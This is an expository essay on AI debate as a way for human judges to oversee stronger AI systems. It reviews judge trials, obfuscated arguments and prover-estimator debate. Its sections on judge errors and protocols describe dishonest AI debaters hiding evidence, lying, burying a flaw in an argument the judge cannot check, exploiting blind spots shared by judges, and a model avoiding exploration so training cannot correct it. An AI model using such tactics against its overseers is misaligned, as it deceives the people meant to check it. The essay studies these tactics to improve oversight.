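The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

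Limiting the AI had a much larger effect. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and began almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 51 words and take about 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They conclude that its advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly.

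This suggests that strategic depth may not be the main danger to a judge, though the experiment did not measure depth directly. The limit changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, which may have discouraged subtler methods. Even with the limit, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

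The conversations also differed from AI debate in that nobody argued the other side and the policy questions had no agreed answer, so we don't know whether the participants ended up closer to the truth. The AI's advantage was 5.4 points among participants who already knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A judge who needs AI debate because she cannot settle the question herself will usually be in the second group.

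Two AI debaters can write equally fast, so speed gives neither an advantage, but the judge still has to read what they write. If each debater wrote six replies of 294 words, she would have to read about 3,500 words, compared with about 600 at the restricted length. The debaters might also have too little space to answer every claim, even without obfuscated arguments, whose false steps neither of them can find. An opponent's failure to answer a claim would then be weaker evidence that the claim was true, and the judge would have to consider why the opponent had answered some claims and not others. A debater can therefore increase the depth of reasoning the judge needs by making more claims than its opponent can answer.

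## What trials of debate show about judges

Trials of debate mostly measure how often judges pick the right answer. It is harder to tell whether the judges asked why a debater made one point and left out another. The best clues are the judges' mistakes and the comments they wrote while judging.

### Trials with human judges

Most of these trials used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a tempting wrong one.

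In the first trial, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022) paid writers to argue for each answer to questions about a story, and gave 194 judges 90 seconds per question. Every judge could look at the story. Some also saw quotations the writers had chosen, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. Quotations raised accuracy from 63–70 percent to 72–74 percent, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. With the arguments added, accuracy was 68–72 percent.

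Because those arguments did not respond to each other, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. It also allowed judges up to five minutes per verdict and kept only the better half of the 32 judges. The arguments still made no significant difference.

Judges who can search the story may have little use for debaters, so later researchers hid it from them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team, take turns as debaters and judges. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. They were right in 84 percent of debates, compared with 74 percent of consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half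 the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find an advantage for debate over consultancy with AI debaters. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. They wrote 16 drafts of each statement, and another model picked the most persuasive one. The 21 judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates and 78 percent after consultancies.

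*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. They assessed factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from one or two copies of GPT-4o.

| Trial | Debaters | Rounds | Accuracy with debate | With one adviser | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
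| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People | 1 | 68–72% | – | 72–74% (story and quotations) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | 2 | 72% | – | 75% (story and quotations) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 2.7 on average | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 3.8 on average | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | 70% | 60% | 61–63% |

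Debate beat a single adviser in three of the four comparisons, but the adviser was a weak baseline. Michael and colleagues call their version a worst case, because an adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is less reliable than most AI systems would be. The benefit of debate also varied. In the COVID-19 trial, judges with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. For sceptics, the difference was 5 points and may have been due to chance. A 2026 experiment on detecting flawed research found no benefit from debate.

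The AI debaters in these trials date from 2023 and 2024, and current systems are far stronger.

### Whether more rounds help

If judges need to see objections answered, their accuracy should rise with the number of rounds. There is little sign of this so far.

In the two-turn trial, each judge gave one verdict before reading the counter-arguments and another afterwards. The share of correct verdicts was 72.8 percent before and 72.2 percent after. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments to make judges more willing to abstain, the share rose from 60.6 percent on the first verdict to 64.7 percent on the second. But judges who saw no arguments improved almost as much, from 63.3 to 66.7 percent, so the gain probably came from a second look at the story. In a sample the researchers checked, at least 85 percent of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they opposed.

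Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. For a judge whose confidence matches her accuracy, going from 70 to 80 percent certainty is worth about 0.16 points on average, three times the cost of a round. Judges often stopped too soon anyway. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could challenge their final reasoning. Another round might have rescued some of those verdicts, although the researchers did not test this. Comparing long debates with short ones would not settle the question, because judges tend to prolong the difficult ones.

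Khan and colleagues gave all their human judges three rounds of debate. None of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they usually decided after the first round, and 44 percent said that more than three rounds would be useful. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy. Khan and colleagues also tried up to six rounds with AI judges. GPT-4-Turbo did about equally well throughout, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse after the second round.

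A more recent experiment with AI judges also found little benefit from long exchanges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and a weaker model judges. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

If judges gain nothing from later rounds, they have less to keep track of, which helps people who can follow only a few steps. But the debaters may have wasted the extra rounds. Khan and colleagues found that honest debaters often repeated old quotations when they could have presented new evidence.

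### Stronger debaters

More skilful debaters made verdicts better in these trials, whereas in the lamp example of Conradie and colleagues, debaters who planned around the judge's reasoning made her verdicts worse. Judges were more accurate when people debated than when GPT-4 did, but less accurate when people replaced GPT-4 as advisers. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ranked 20 AI debaters by how often they persuaded an AI judge. The judge was right more often with more persuasive debaters, but made more mistakes with more persuasive advisers. Human judges also did worse with two weaker debaters, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4-Turbo.

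This is probably because skill helps an honest debater more, since the story contains better evidence for the right answer. With a single adviser, nobody uses that evidence against a skilful liar.

However, choosing the best of 16 drafts probably rewards clear writing and well-chosen quotations more than anticipating a judge's suspicions. Michael and colleagues warn that the dishonest human debaters in their trial may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. The trials therefore do not test the kind of debater that Conradie and colleagues describe.

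### How judges went wrong

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both read the sessions that judges got wrong and recorded the causes. A mistake can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100 percent.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates, Michael | Debates, Khan | Consultancies, Michael | Consultancies, Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
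| The judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| The judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | – | 8% | – |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% | 0% | – |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser | – | – | 52% | 74% |

The percentages from Michael and colleagues rest on only about 25 mistakes of each kind. Khan and colleagues examined 161 mistakes in all.

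In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to produce a quotation that would have settled the question. A judge who assumed that the debater would have shown a good quotation if there were one would have been wrong in these cases, although the assumption holds for a perfect debater. In some debates the honest side left a point unanswered, and a judge who took that as a concession would have favoured the liar. Neither team recorded how often judges reasoned this way, and some of these judges may have had too little evidence.

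Consultancies raise the problem of silence more directly. Khan and colleagues explain that dishonest advisers quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would disprove it. When a judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, she could not tell whether none existed or the adviser was hiding it. If dishonest advisers always hide the evidence successfully, they are as likely to be silent as honest ones, so a judge who thought an adviser was 50 percent likely to be honest should not change her estimate.

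Judges tended to believe the adviser. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. The results of Rahman and colleagues imply that judges ended up agreeing with the adviser 84 percent of the time when the adviser was right and 63 percent of the time when the adviser was wrong. Among judges who had the right answer before a dishonest adviser argued against it, half changed their minds. These judges were somewhat skeptical, since someone who always believed the adviser would have agreed equally often in both cases, but they did not discount the adviser's claims nearly enough.

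The judges were also too confident. A judge who rates the two answers equally likely at the start of a session scores −1 under the scoring rule of Michael and colleagues. Judges of human advisers were right 74 percent of the time but averaged −1.24, because they lost so many points for extra rounds and confident mistakes. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

### The reasons judges gave

In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 81 percent of judges said they relied mainly on quotations to decide. Judges in the two-turn trial said they looked for logical inconsistencies and used quotations to rule out answers. Several preferred whichever answer came with more detail, which is a poor guide. In the one-turn trial, every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although longer arguments were no more likely to be right.

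Some judges did consider the writers' motives. Of the 91 people who answered a survey after the one-turn trial, 21 said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, some only after several had misled them. These judges were no more accurate than the rest. Their mistrust was reasonable, since one of the two writers always defended a wrong answer, but by ignoring both writers they also ignored the honest one.

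Judges can also reason about the person who wrote the question. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, one judge initially favoured an answer because it seemed too clever for the question's writer to have invented as a wrong option. The judge made this guess before the adviser had said anything, and it was correct.

### What judges read into omissions

Several verdicts in the transcripts that Michael and colleagues published depended on something a debater had not said. One debate was about why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to two Cubans. The honest debater argued that Pashkov wanted to use them as scapegoats, and quoted a later scene in which he leaves their invoice in a stolen car. The judge gave this answer a probability of 99 percent, partly because the opponent "hasn't contested any of it", which was a sound inference.

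Another judge reached the wrong conclusion by predicting how the debate would continue. After one round of a debate about a story called *The Avenger*, the judge thought that the honest debater's case was weak and that there was "likely to be no follow up". The judge ended the debate with 70 percent confidence in the wrong answer, before the honest debater could reply.

Judges also treated false statements as proof of dishonesty. In a debate about a story called *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater misread where a thief had hidden some emeralds. The opponent called this a lie, and the honest debater admitted the error. The judge ruled for the opponent with 90 percent confidence and wrote that the lies alone were reason enough. This judge considered what a false statement reveals about a debater but did not allow for an honest mistake. Michael and colleagues also describe a debater on the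 honest side who lost after lying deliberately in the hope of winning.

The question about Pashkov came up again in a consultancy, this time with an adviser who argued for the wrong answer. The judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater might use for the other side. The adviser mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans, but left out the Cubans' complaint that a Russian had framed them. After eleven statements from the adviser, the judge suspected that evidence "could be being hidden here" but still chose the adviser's answer, with 60 percent confidence. Suspicion may have kept that confidence low.

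The adviser's partial answer may have been a tactic. Michael and colleagues list advice from the participants' regular meetings about sessions that had gone wrong. A dishonest adviser could deny that contrary evidence existed, but seeming cooperative could work better if the judge was getting suspicious. Judges learned not to trust an adviser just for engaging with them. This advice covers several levels of reasoning. The judge suspects that the adviser is hiding something, the adviser prepares for this by appearing helpful, and the judge learns to discount the helpfulness. But these participants had months of practice and worked out their tactics as a group, so a new judge working alone might not get as far.

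A careful judge could sometimes catch an omission without guessing at the adviser's thoughts. In the story *Muck Man*, convicts can shorten their sentences by becoming "changelings", whose bodies suit life on other planets. The adviser argued that the main benefit was superhuman powers. Each quotation came with numbers marking its place in the story, and the judge kept asking for the text between quotations. When the adviser quoted the words on either side of a short gap, the judge insisted on seeing the missing text and learned that "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine statements from the adviser, the judge finished with 90 percent confidence in the right answer.

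Michael and colleagues chose most of these transcripts because they were interesting, so the transcripts cannot show how common such inferences are. *Jupiter's Joke*, however, comes from a random sample of five human debates.

### AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough for researchers to test thousands of debates. In the main comparison by Khan and colleagues, the best AI judge was right 76 percent of the time after debates, 54 percent after consultancies and 48 percent with neither. Debate helped both AI and human judges, but the humans scored higher in all three conditions.

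Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test which parts of a debate helped. The judges were least accurate when debaters could only make arguments and most accurate when debaters could only show quotations. Adding arguments to quotations helped the liar more than the honest debater. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they wanted a format that was natural for people.

Quotations matter less when the judge can already see everything relevant. Elasky and colleagues report that Kenton and others (2024) found weak or no benefits from debate under those conditions. In their own experiment, the judge saw a whole programming task or visual puzzle and a proposed solution. They tested five pairs of models and measured accuracy with a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three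 pairs and made no difference for the other two.

In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's objection as testimony and did not test it. A human judge could also take a debater's word for something she could check. But the critics in these two pairs were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so checking their objections might not have helped much. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues could not separate these two explanations for the lack of benefit.

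AI judges are weak evidence about human judges because the two make different mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges favoured longer arguments, changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. They were overconfident after debates, while the human judges were underconfident. AI judges and people did not always find the same debaters most persuasive. Carro and colleagues found that human judges corrected their views through debate but weaker AI models did not.

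AI judges can also do better than human judges. In the COVID-19 trial, Rahman and colleagues instructed AI judges to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the people themselves. Current models also use more steps of reasoning than most people in strategic games, so an AI judge might recognise a liar's plan that would fool a person.

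### Accuracy and depth of reasoning

None of these trials measured how many steps of strategic reasoning the judges took, and we cannot infer it from accuracy alone. Suppose quotations settle 76 percent of debates, and a judge who never thinks about motives guesses in the rest. She will be right in 76 + 12 = 88 percent of debates, which matches the accuracy of the judges in Khan and colleagues' trial. Now suppose quotations settle only 60 percent, but a second judge gets 70 percent of the remaining debates right by thinking about what each debater left out. Her accuracy is also 60 + 28 = 88 percent. Without verified quotations, the first judge would do much worse, but the second might still do fairly well.

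Since most judges said they relied on quotations, the first description may be more accurate. But people do not always notice how they reach a decision, and some judges in the transcripts clearly drew conclusions from silence.

Khan and colleagues raised the accuracy of debate from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent by combining the verdicts of several judges, with up to six votes per question, weighted by confidence. Voting would not have helped if nearly all judges had missed the same step in a liar's reasoning, so this is weak evidence that most errors were of another kind. However, Khan and colleagues could not tell whether voting corrected the mistakes of individual judges or of individual debaters.

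A more direct test would compare debates that judges can settle by checking a quotation with debates in which the only clue is that an opponent did not challenge a claim. Judges who did well on the first kind and no better than chance on the second would be relying on quoted evidence alone.

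## Protocols that leave the judge one small step to check

A judge who relies on quotations and ignores the debaters' motives will do well if every debate ends in a quotation, or in something just as easy to check. Researchers have tried to design rules that guarantee such an ending. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a long piece of code and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the code or wondering why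 the reviewer picked that step.

### A few statements at a time

A judge who can hold only three statements in mind at once could still settle a long debate if the debaters arranged it so that each step the judge had to check involved at most three statements.

Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a physical simulation that would use the same repeated halving as their debate about prime numbers. Suppose the simulation has 1,024 steps and the question is how it ends. Alice states the results after 512 and 1,024 steps, and Bob says which half contains an error. After ten rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, and the judge works out that step.

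At any moment the judge needs only the results at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. She can forget the earlier rounds, and a different person could judge each round. Irving and colleagues suggest that most arguments that seem too long to shorten can be split this way. A debater can state the conclusion of the first half and then argue about whichever half is in dispute.

If Bob can always tell which half contains an error, a false answer from Alice will lead to a false step that the judge can see. The method works only for simulations without chance, because two honest debaters could get different results from a random step. The judge must also be able to see the deciding fact. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if nobody ever reveals the coin.

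### Cross-examination

A dishonest debater arguing in ordinary language can also escape refutation by changing what a claim means. Suppose Alice says a company is profitable. If Bob shows that it is running out of cash, she can say she meant profit in the accounting sense. If he then attacks the accounts, she can say she meant cash flow. A judge who sees only the last few statements may find Alice's final position reasonable, although no single meaning of "profitable" would have survived both attacks.

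Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy in 2020. They used recursive debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims, the other chooses one to dispute, and they repeat the process with that subclaim. Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice what "profitable" means. The copy has seen the debate only up to the point where Alice made her claim, so it cannot choose a meaning to avoid Bob's later attack. If its answer contradicts what Alice said later, Bob shows the judge both answers.

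The judge only has to notice the contradiction. Without cross-examination, the judge might have had to ask whether Alice was vague on purpose, which requires thinking about what Alice expected Bob to say. The method assumes that the copy is cut off from the later debate and that Alice cannot choose one misleading meaning in advance and stick to it. If she does, her answers will be consistent, and Bob will have to show that the claim is false under that meaning.

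### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate has a more serious weakness, because a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 100 subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither debater can find it. Bob has to dispute one subclaim, so he picks at random. He has a 99 percent chance of picking a true one, which Alice can then defend honestly. If she can hide an error in the same way one level further down, his chance of reaching the error falls to one in 10,000.

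Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It undermines the inference that an argument is sound because an opponent looked for a flaw and found none. If the judge begins with a probability of 1/2 that Alice's answer is right, and any wrong argument from her would contain one error that Bob can find only by luck, then after Bob fails to find it the probability is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.503.

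The judge has learned almost nothing from Bob's failure to find an error. Deeper reasoning about the debaters would not help her. She may realise that Alice would hide an error if she could and that Bob would expose it if he could, but Bob would also have found no error in an honest argument with 100 true subclaims.

For a real case, suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She divides the possible factors into three ranges, 2 to 30, 31 to 60 and 61 to 89, and says that none contains a factor. Bob can find by trial that 83 divides 8,051, and the judge can check it. But if the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. The Miller–Rabin test can still quickly show that the number is not prime, without revealing a factor. Both debaters then know that one of Alice's ranges must contain a factor, but neither knows which.

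Bob would win if the rules let him present the test to the judge as his own argument. The rules of recursive debate require him to attack one of Alice's subclaims instead, and for many questions there may be no convenient test to present. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in experiments Barnes described in 2020, and suggest that debates may often tend towards such arguments.

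The original theory of debate avoids the problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Its PSPACE result depends on this assumption, because such debaters can always find the error.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a stricter solution in 2024, called doubly-efficient debate. Alice must write out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge each one. Bob reads all of it and points to a wrong step, which the judge then checks.

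The circuit debate, in which Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob points to a faulty one, has the same form. Bob can find any error because he can check each gate about as easily as the judge can. An honest debater can therefore always win with not much more computation than going through the argument once. If the argument has a million steps, Alice writes them all, Bob reads them all, and the judge checks one or a few.

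This rule limits Alice to arguments that someone could write out in full. For the 600-digit number, she would have to show a division for every possible factor, which would take longer than the age of the universe. That is a good result when she is lying, but the rule also burdens honest debaters. In the programming example, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the author would have to document how and why every part of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters could skip nearly all of that and examine only the part in dispute.

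### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate tries to keep the short path of recursive debate without requiring Bob to find the hidden error. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the question into subclaims.
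3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A computer uses those probabilities to draw a random set of true and false subclaims, and works out what they would imply for the original question. Alice earns a reward if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and pays a penalty if it was off in the other direction.
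5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with it until the subclaim is small enough for a person to check.
6. The judge says whether it is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's last probability was from the judge's answer, and whether she named the right direction.

The judge sees only the last subclaim and its evidence. She does not choose a winner, and she does not need to know Bob's probabilities or which debater doubted which claim.

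To illustrate the rewards, suppose Alice correctly says that more than half of 60 studies support a drug (40 do). The debate has one level of subclaims, each about one study. The opening answer is worth 1/16 of a point, the computer's comparison up to 1/4, and the judge's check up to 1. If Bob agrees with Alice throughout, she earns 1/16 of a point.

Suppose Bob says instead that Alice's answer is certainly false. Alice loses the opening reward, but Bob now has to give probabilities for the studies. To stay consistent, he has to say that at least ten of the 40 favourable studies are wrong, so the average chance he gives of a study being wrong must be at least 25 percent. Alice then picks one, the judge finds it sound, and she earns at least 0.25. If Bob admits that the studies are sound, his figures contradict his opening estimate and Alice earns 0.25 from the computer's comparison, so he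 loses by lying in either case.

Next, consider an obfuscated argument, which Bob can beat without finding the error. Alice presents a false proof with 60 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can find the wrong step. Bob says that the proof fails, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Alice picks a step and says that Bob has underestimated the chance that it is sound. She earns 1/60 of a point if the step is sound, which happens 59 times in 60, and loses 59/60 if it is wrong. Her average reward is zero, so she would have done better to admit at the start that the proof fails, which would have earned her 1/16.

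Bob can use the same tactic against a correct proof. If all 60 steps are sound, he can still say that exactly one is wrong and give each a 1/60 chance of being it. Alice picks a step, the judge approves it, and Alice earns 1/60, or about 0.02. She would have earned 0.06 if Bob had been honest, so he gains by disputing a proof he may know is correct. The judge cannot help, because she sees a sound step almost every time, whether or not the proof is correct.

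### Stability

The drug argument survives Bob's doubts because it does not depend on any one study, whereas the proof fails if any step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the difference with a number, ρ. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability that its conclusion changes is then at most

ρ × ε,

however the errors are distributed among the subclaims. For the drug, ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 percent. For the proof, ρ is 60. A 1 percent chance of error in each step could add up to a 60 percent chance that the proof fails, if no two errors ever occur together.

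Each stage is worth ρ times as much as the one before. An honest Alice may lose points while Bob's figures are wrong but consistent with one another. Eventually he must either contradict himself or face the judge's check, and by then the stakes are high enough for Alice to recover what she lost.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d levels of subclaims. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. And for any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average reward to about

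(the share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1).

Lying therefore lowers Alice's expected reward. Only the result about an honest Alice requires her argument to be stable. If it is unstable, she may lose even though she is right, but there is still a Bob who can stop her from gaining by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this tradeoff because the rules provide no way to tell a true unstable argument from a false one. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training should teach her to find it.

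Training also takes fewer debates when arguments are stable. In ordinary recursive debate with ten subclaims at each of three levels, a Bob who picks subclaims at random would reach a single hidden error about once in 1,000 debates. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4^3, or 64, debates to give a useful training signal.

The conditions are strict, however. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that in equilibrium Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if each condition fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them. Guaranteeing 95 percent accuracy requires ε = 0.01. With ρ = 4 and one level of subclaims, Alice must be able to answer every subclaim, and have a stable argument, on all but about one question in 1,600, or one in 25,600 with three levels. The theorem does not cover looser conditions, though debate might still work well under them.

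An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. The 2026 version corrects this.

### From the judge to the debaters

The debaters still have to reason strategically. Alice has to predict which of Bob's estimates is furthest from the truth, and in which direction. Bob has to give estimates whose errors form no pattern she can find. If he habitually overrates claims about software libraries, for example, Alice can steer every debate towards a library and gain the difference between his estimate and the truth. His best estimates therefore depend on what Alice can notice as well as on what he knows about the question.

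In the proof, Alice commits to a strategy first, knowing that Bob will then find the best response to it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the guessing game's terms, Bob reasons one step beyond Alice, Alice allows for that step, and the judge stays at level 0.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend imitating this order in training by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Bob has adapted to her current strategy by the time she learns from a debate. They also recommend giving the two debaters different jobs. In many experiments so far, the debaters differed only in speaking order.

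Training might not find a good enough Bob. The proof shows that he exists by describing a procedure that adjusts his estimates until Alice cannot tell them from the truth. But nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which would take too much computation to find. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice divides each question into a few parts. Bob could avoid this computation in the 60-step proof only because every step looked equally doubtful.

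Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging the success of training by Alice's average reward, because it should fall below a known threshold if she cannot argue honestly and stably. This test relies on a strong Bob, since a dishonest Alice could earn as much as an honest one if he has missed some weakness in his own estimates. The judge in an ordinary debate has to ask whether the opponent would have caught a lie, but in prover-estimator debate that question falls to the people who run the training, who can investigate it over thousands of debates with known answers.

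The final check uses a form of cross-examination. The evidence for the last subclaim comes from running Alice again without showing her any of the debate. She therefore cannot invent different evidence for each challenge, and all her lowest-level answers have to fit one underlying argument. Again, the judge doesn't have to consider whether Alice has adapted her story to Bob's doubts.

### Questions that resist small checks

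The examples that work best are calculations, computer code and counts of studies, which come with a clear rule for combining the small answers into a large one. Many questions that people would want to use debate for have no such rule. Irving and colleagues give the example of whether to interview a job applicant called Eve, based on her résumé and past work. A debater could divide this into smaller questions that a judge could check, such as whether she has led a project or whether her code contains serious errors. But the hard part of the decision is how much leading a project should count against three serious errors, and the judge can't settle that by checking a single fact.

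The theory of prover-estimator debate takes the rule for combining subclaims as given, so its guarantee does not cover whether the rule is good. A debater could dispute the rule, but the judge would then face a question about Eve that is no smaller than the original. The judge might start to wonder why Alice proposed a rule that favours her own answer, which is the kind of reasoning the protocol was meant to remove.

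Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the opposite difficulty, which arises in questions that divide neatly but depend on every part, most clearly in mathematical proofs. They suggest that debaters could write such parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant questions fall into one of these groups. A legal case might not fit either group, because it might rest on much overlapping testimony and also on the exact wording of one clause. A computer cannot check the clause if it needs human interpretation, and the argument is unstable if everything depends on that clause.

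They also argue that people should distrust an argument that combines many imprecise judgements and depends on all of them being right. This seems reasonable for an argument with 60 uncertain steps, but it means a judge may miss some true answers that both debaters know.

### Errors that judges share

A judge can get even a small step wrong. Adding more judges helps if they make different mistakes. When each of three judges has a 90 percent chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90 percent of the time, however many judges there are.

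The debaters can also choose which step the judge sees. Suppose she would misjudge 1 percent of steps picked at random. An argument with 60 steps then has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one that she would misjudge, and a debater who knows her weaknesses can lead her to it. The judge therefore has to be reliable on the steps that a skilful debater would pick, not only on ordinary questions.

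Training could make this worse. Suppose people routinely fail to notice when a medical study has excluded patients who quit because of side effects, and ten of the 40 favourable studies have this fault. The drug does not have a majority of sound studies behind it. If Bob doubts one of the ten and Alice sends it to the judge, the judge approves it and Bob loses points. He learns to stop raising the fault, although he was right, and Alice learns to rely on studies that have it.

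The mathematical guarantee does not exclude this. The theorem defines the correct answer as the one that follows from human judgement of the small steps, so if Alice exploits an error that everyone shares, her answer counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems future protocols need to address, along with the possibility that debaters could hide information in how they word subclaims.

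Irving and colleagues propose training an AI model to predict human verdicts, so that people have to judge only a small share of debates. They note that training on human answers can remove random errors, but a model that predicts people accurately would reproduce the mistakes that human judges share.

### The case for relying on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to be true before developers could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers only low-stakes uses, where no single mistake would be a disaster. That limit fits prover-estimator debate, which is meant to produce good answers on average rather than a correct verdict in every debate.

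The sketch requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments cannot defeat, as well as exploration guarantees. A model could preserve a habit by never trying the strategies that would earn more reward, since training cannot reinforce something the model never does. For instance, if Bob avoided doubting a certain kind of claim, Alice could lie about it freely. One proposed test is to look for circumstances in which the model would answer differently. Developers would have to prove only that the model is not passing up a substantial amount of reward, not that it has no hidden plans.

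In a summary of the sketch, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) add good human input to the list of conditions. They write that debate would then solve outer alignment, the problem of ensuring that training rewards the behaviour people actually want. The human input condition fails if human answers to the small steps share a serious error, even when the protocol works perfectly.

Researchers disagree about how likely it is that anyone can meet such conditions for very capable systems. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions. Irving, now chief scientist at a new organisation, Resolution, signalled strong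 disagreement. The theorems cannot settle this dispute, because a person could accept the whole proof and still doubt that a company under pressure to release a model would confirm that its arguments were stable, its Bob was strong enough and its judges had no common blind spot.

The last of these is probably the easiest to study, because it does not require advanced debaters. Researchers could give many people the same small steps, with known answers, and see whether they get the same ones wrong. They could then let a debater pick the steps and measure how much the error rate rises.

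## Judging rules that require less strategic reasoning

Many questions do not divide into steps a person can check one at a time, so the judge may still have to draw conclusions from how the debaters behave. The designers of a debate can do some of that reasoning in advance and give her rules to follow. Courts do this when they place the burden of proof on one side, so that a juror does not have to work out why the prosecutor left a charge unproven.

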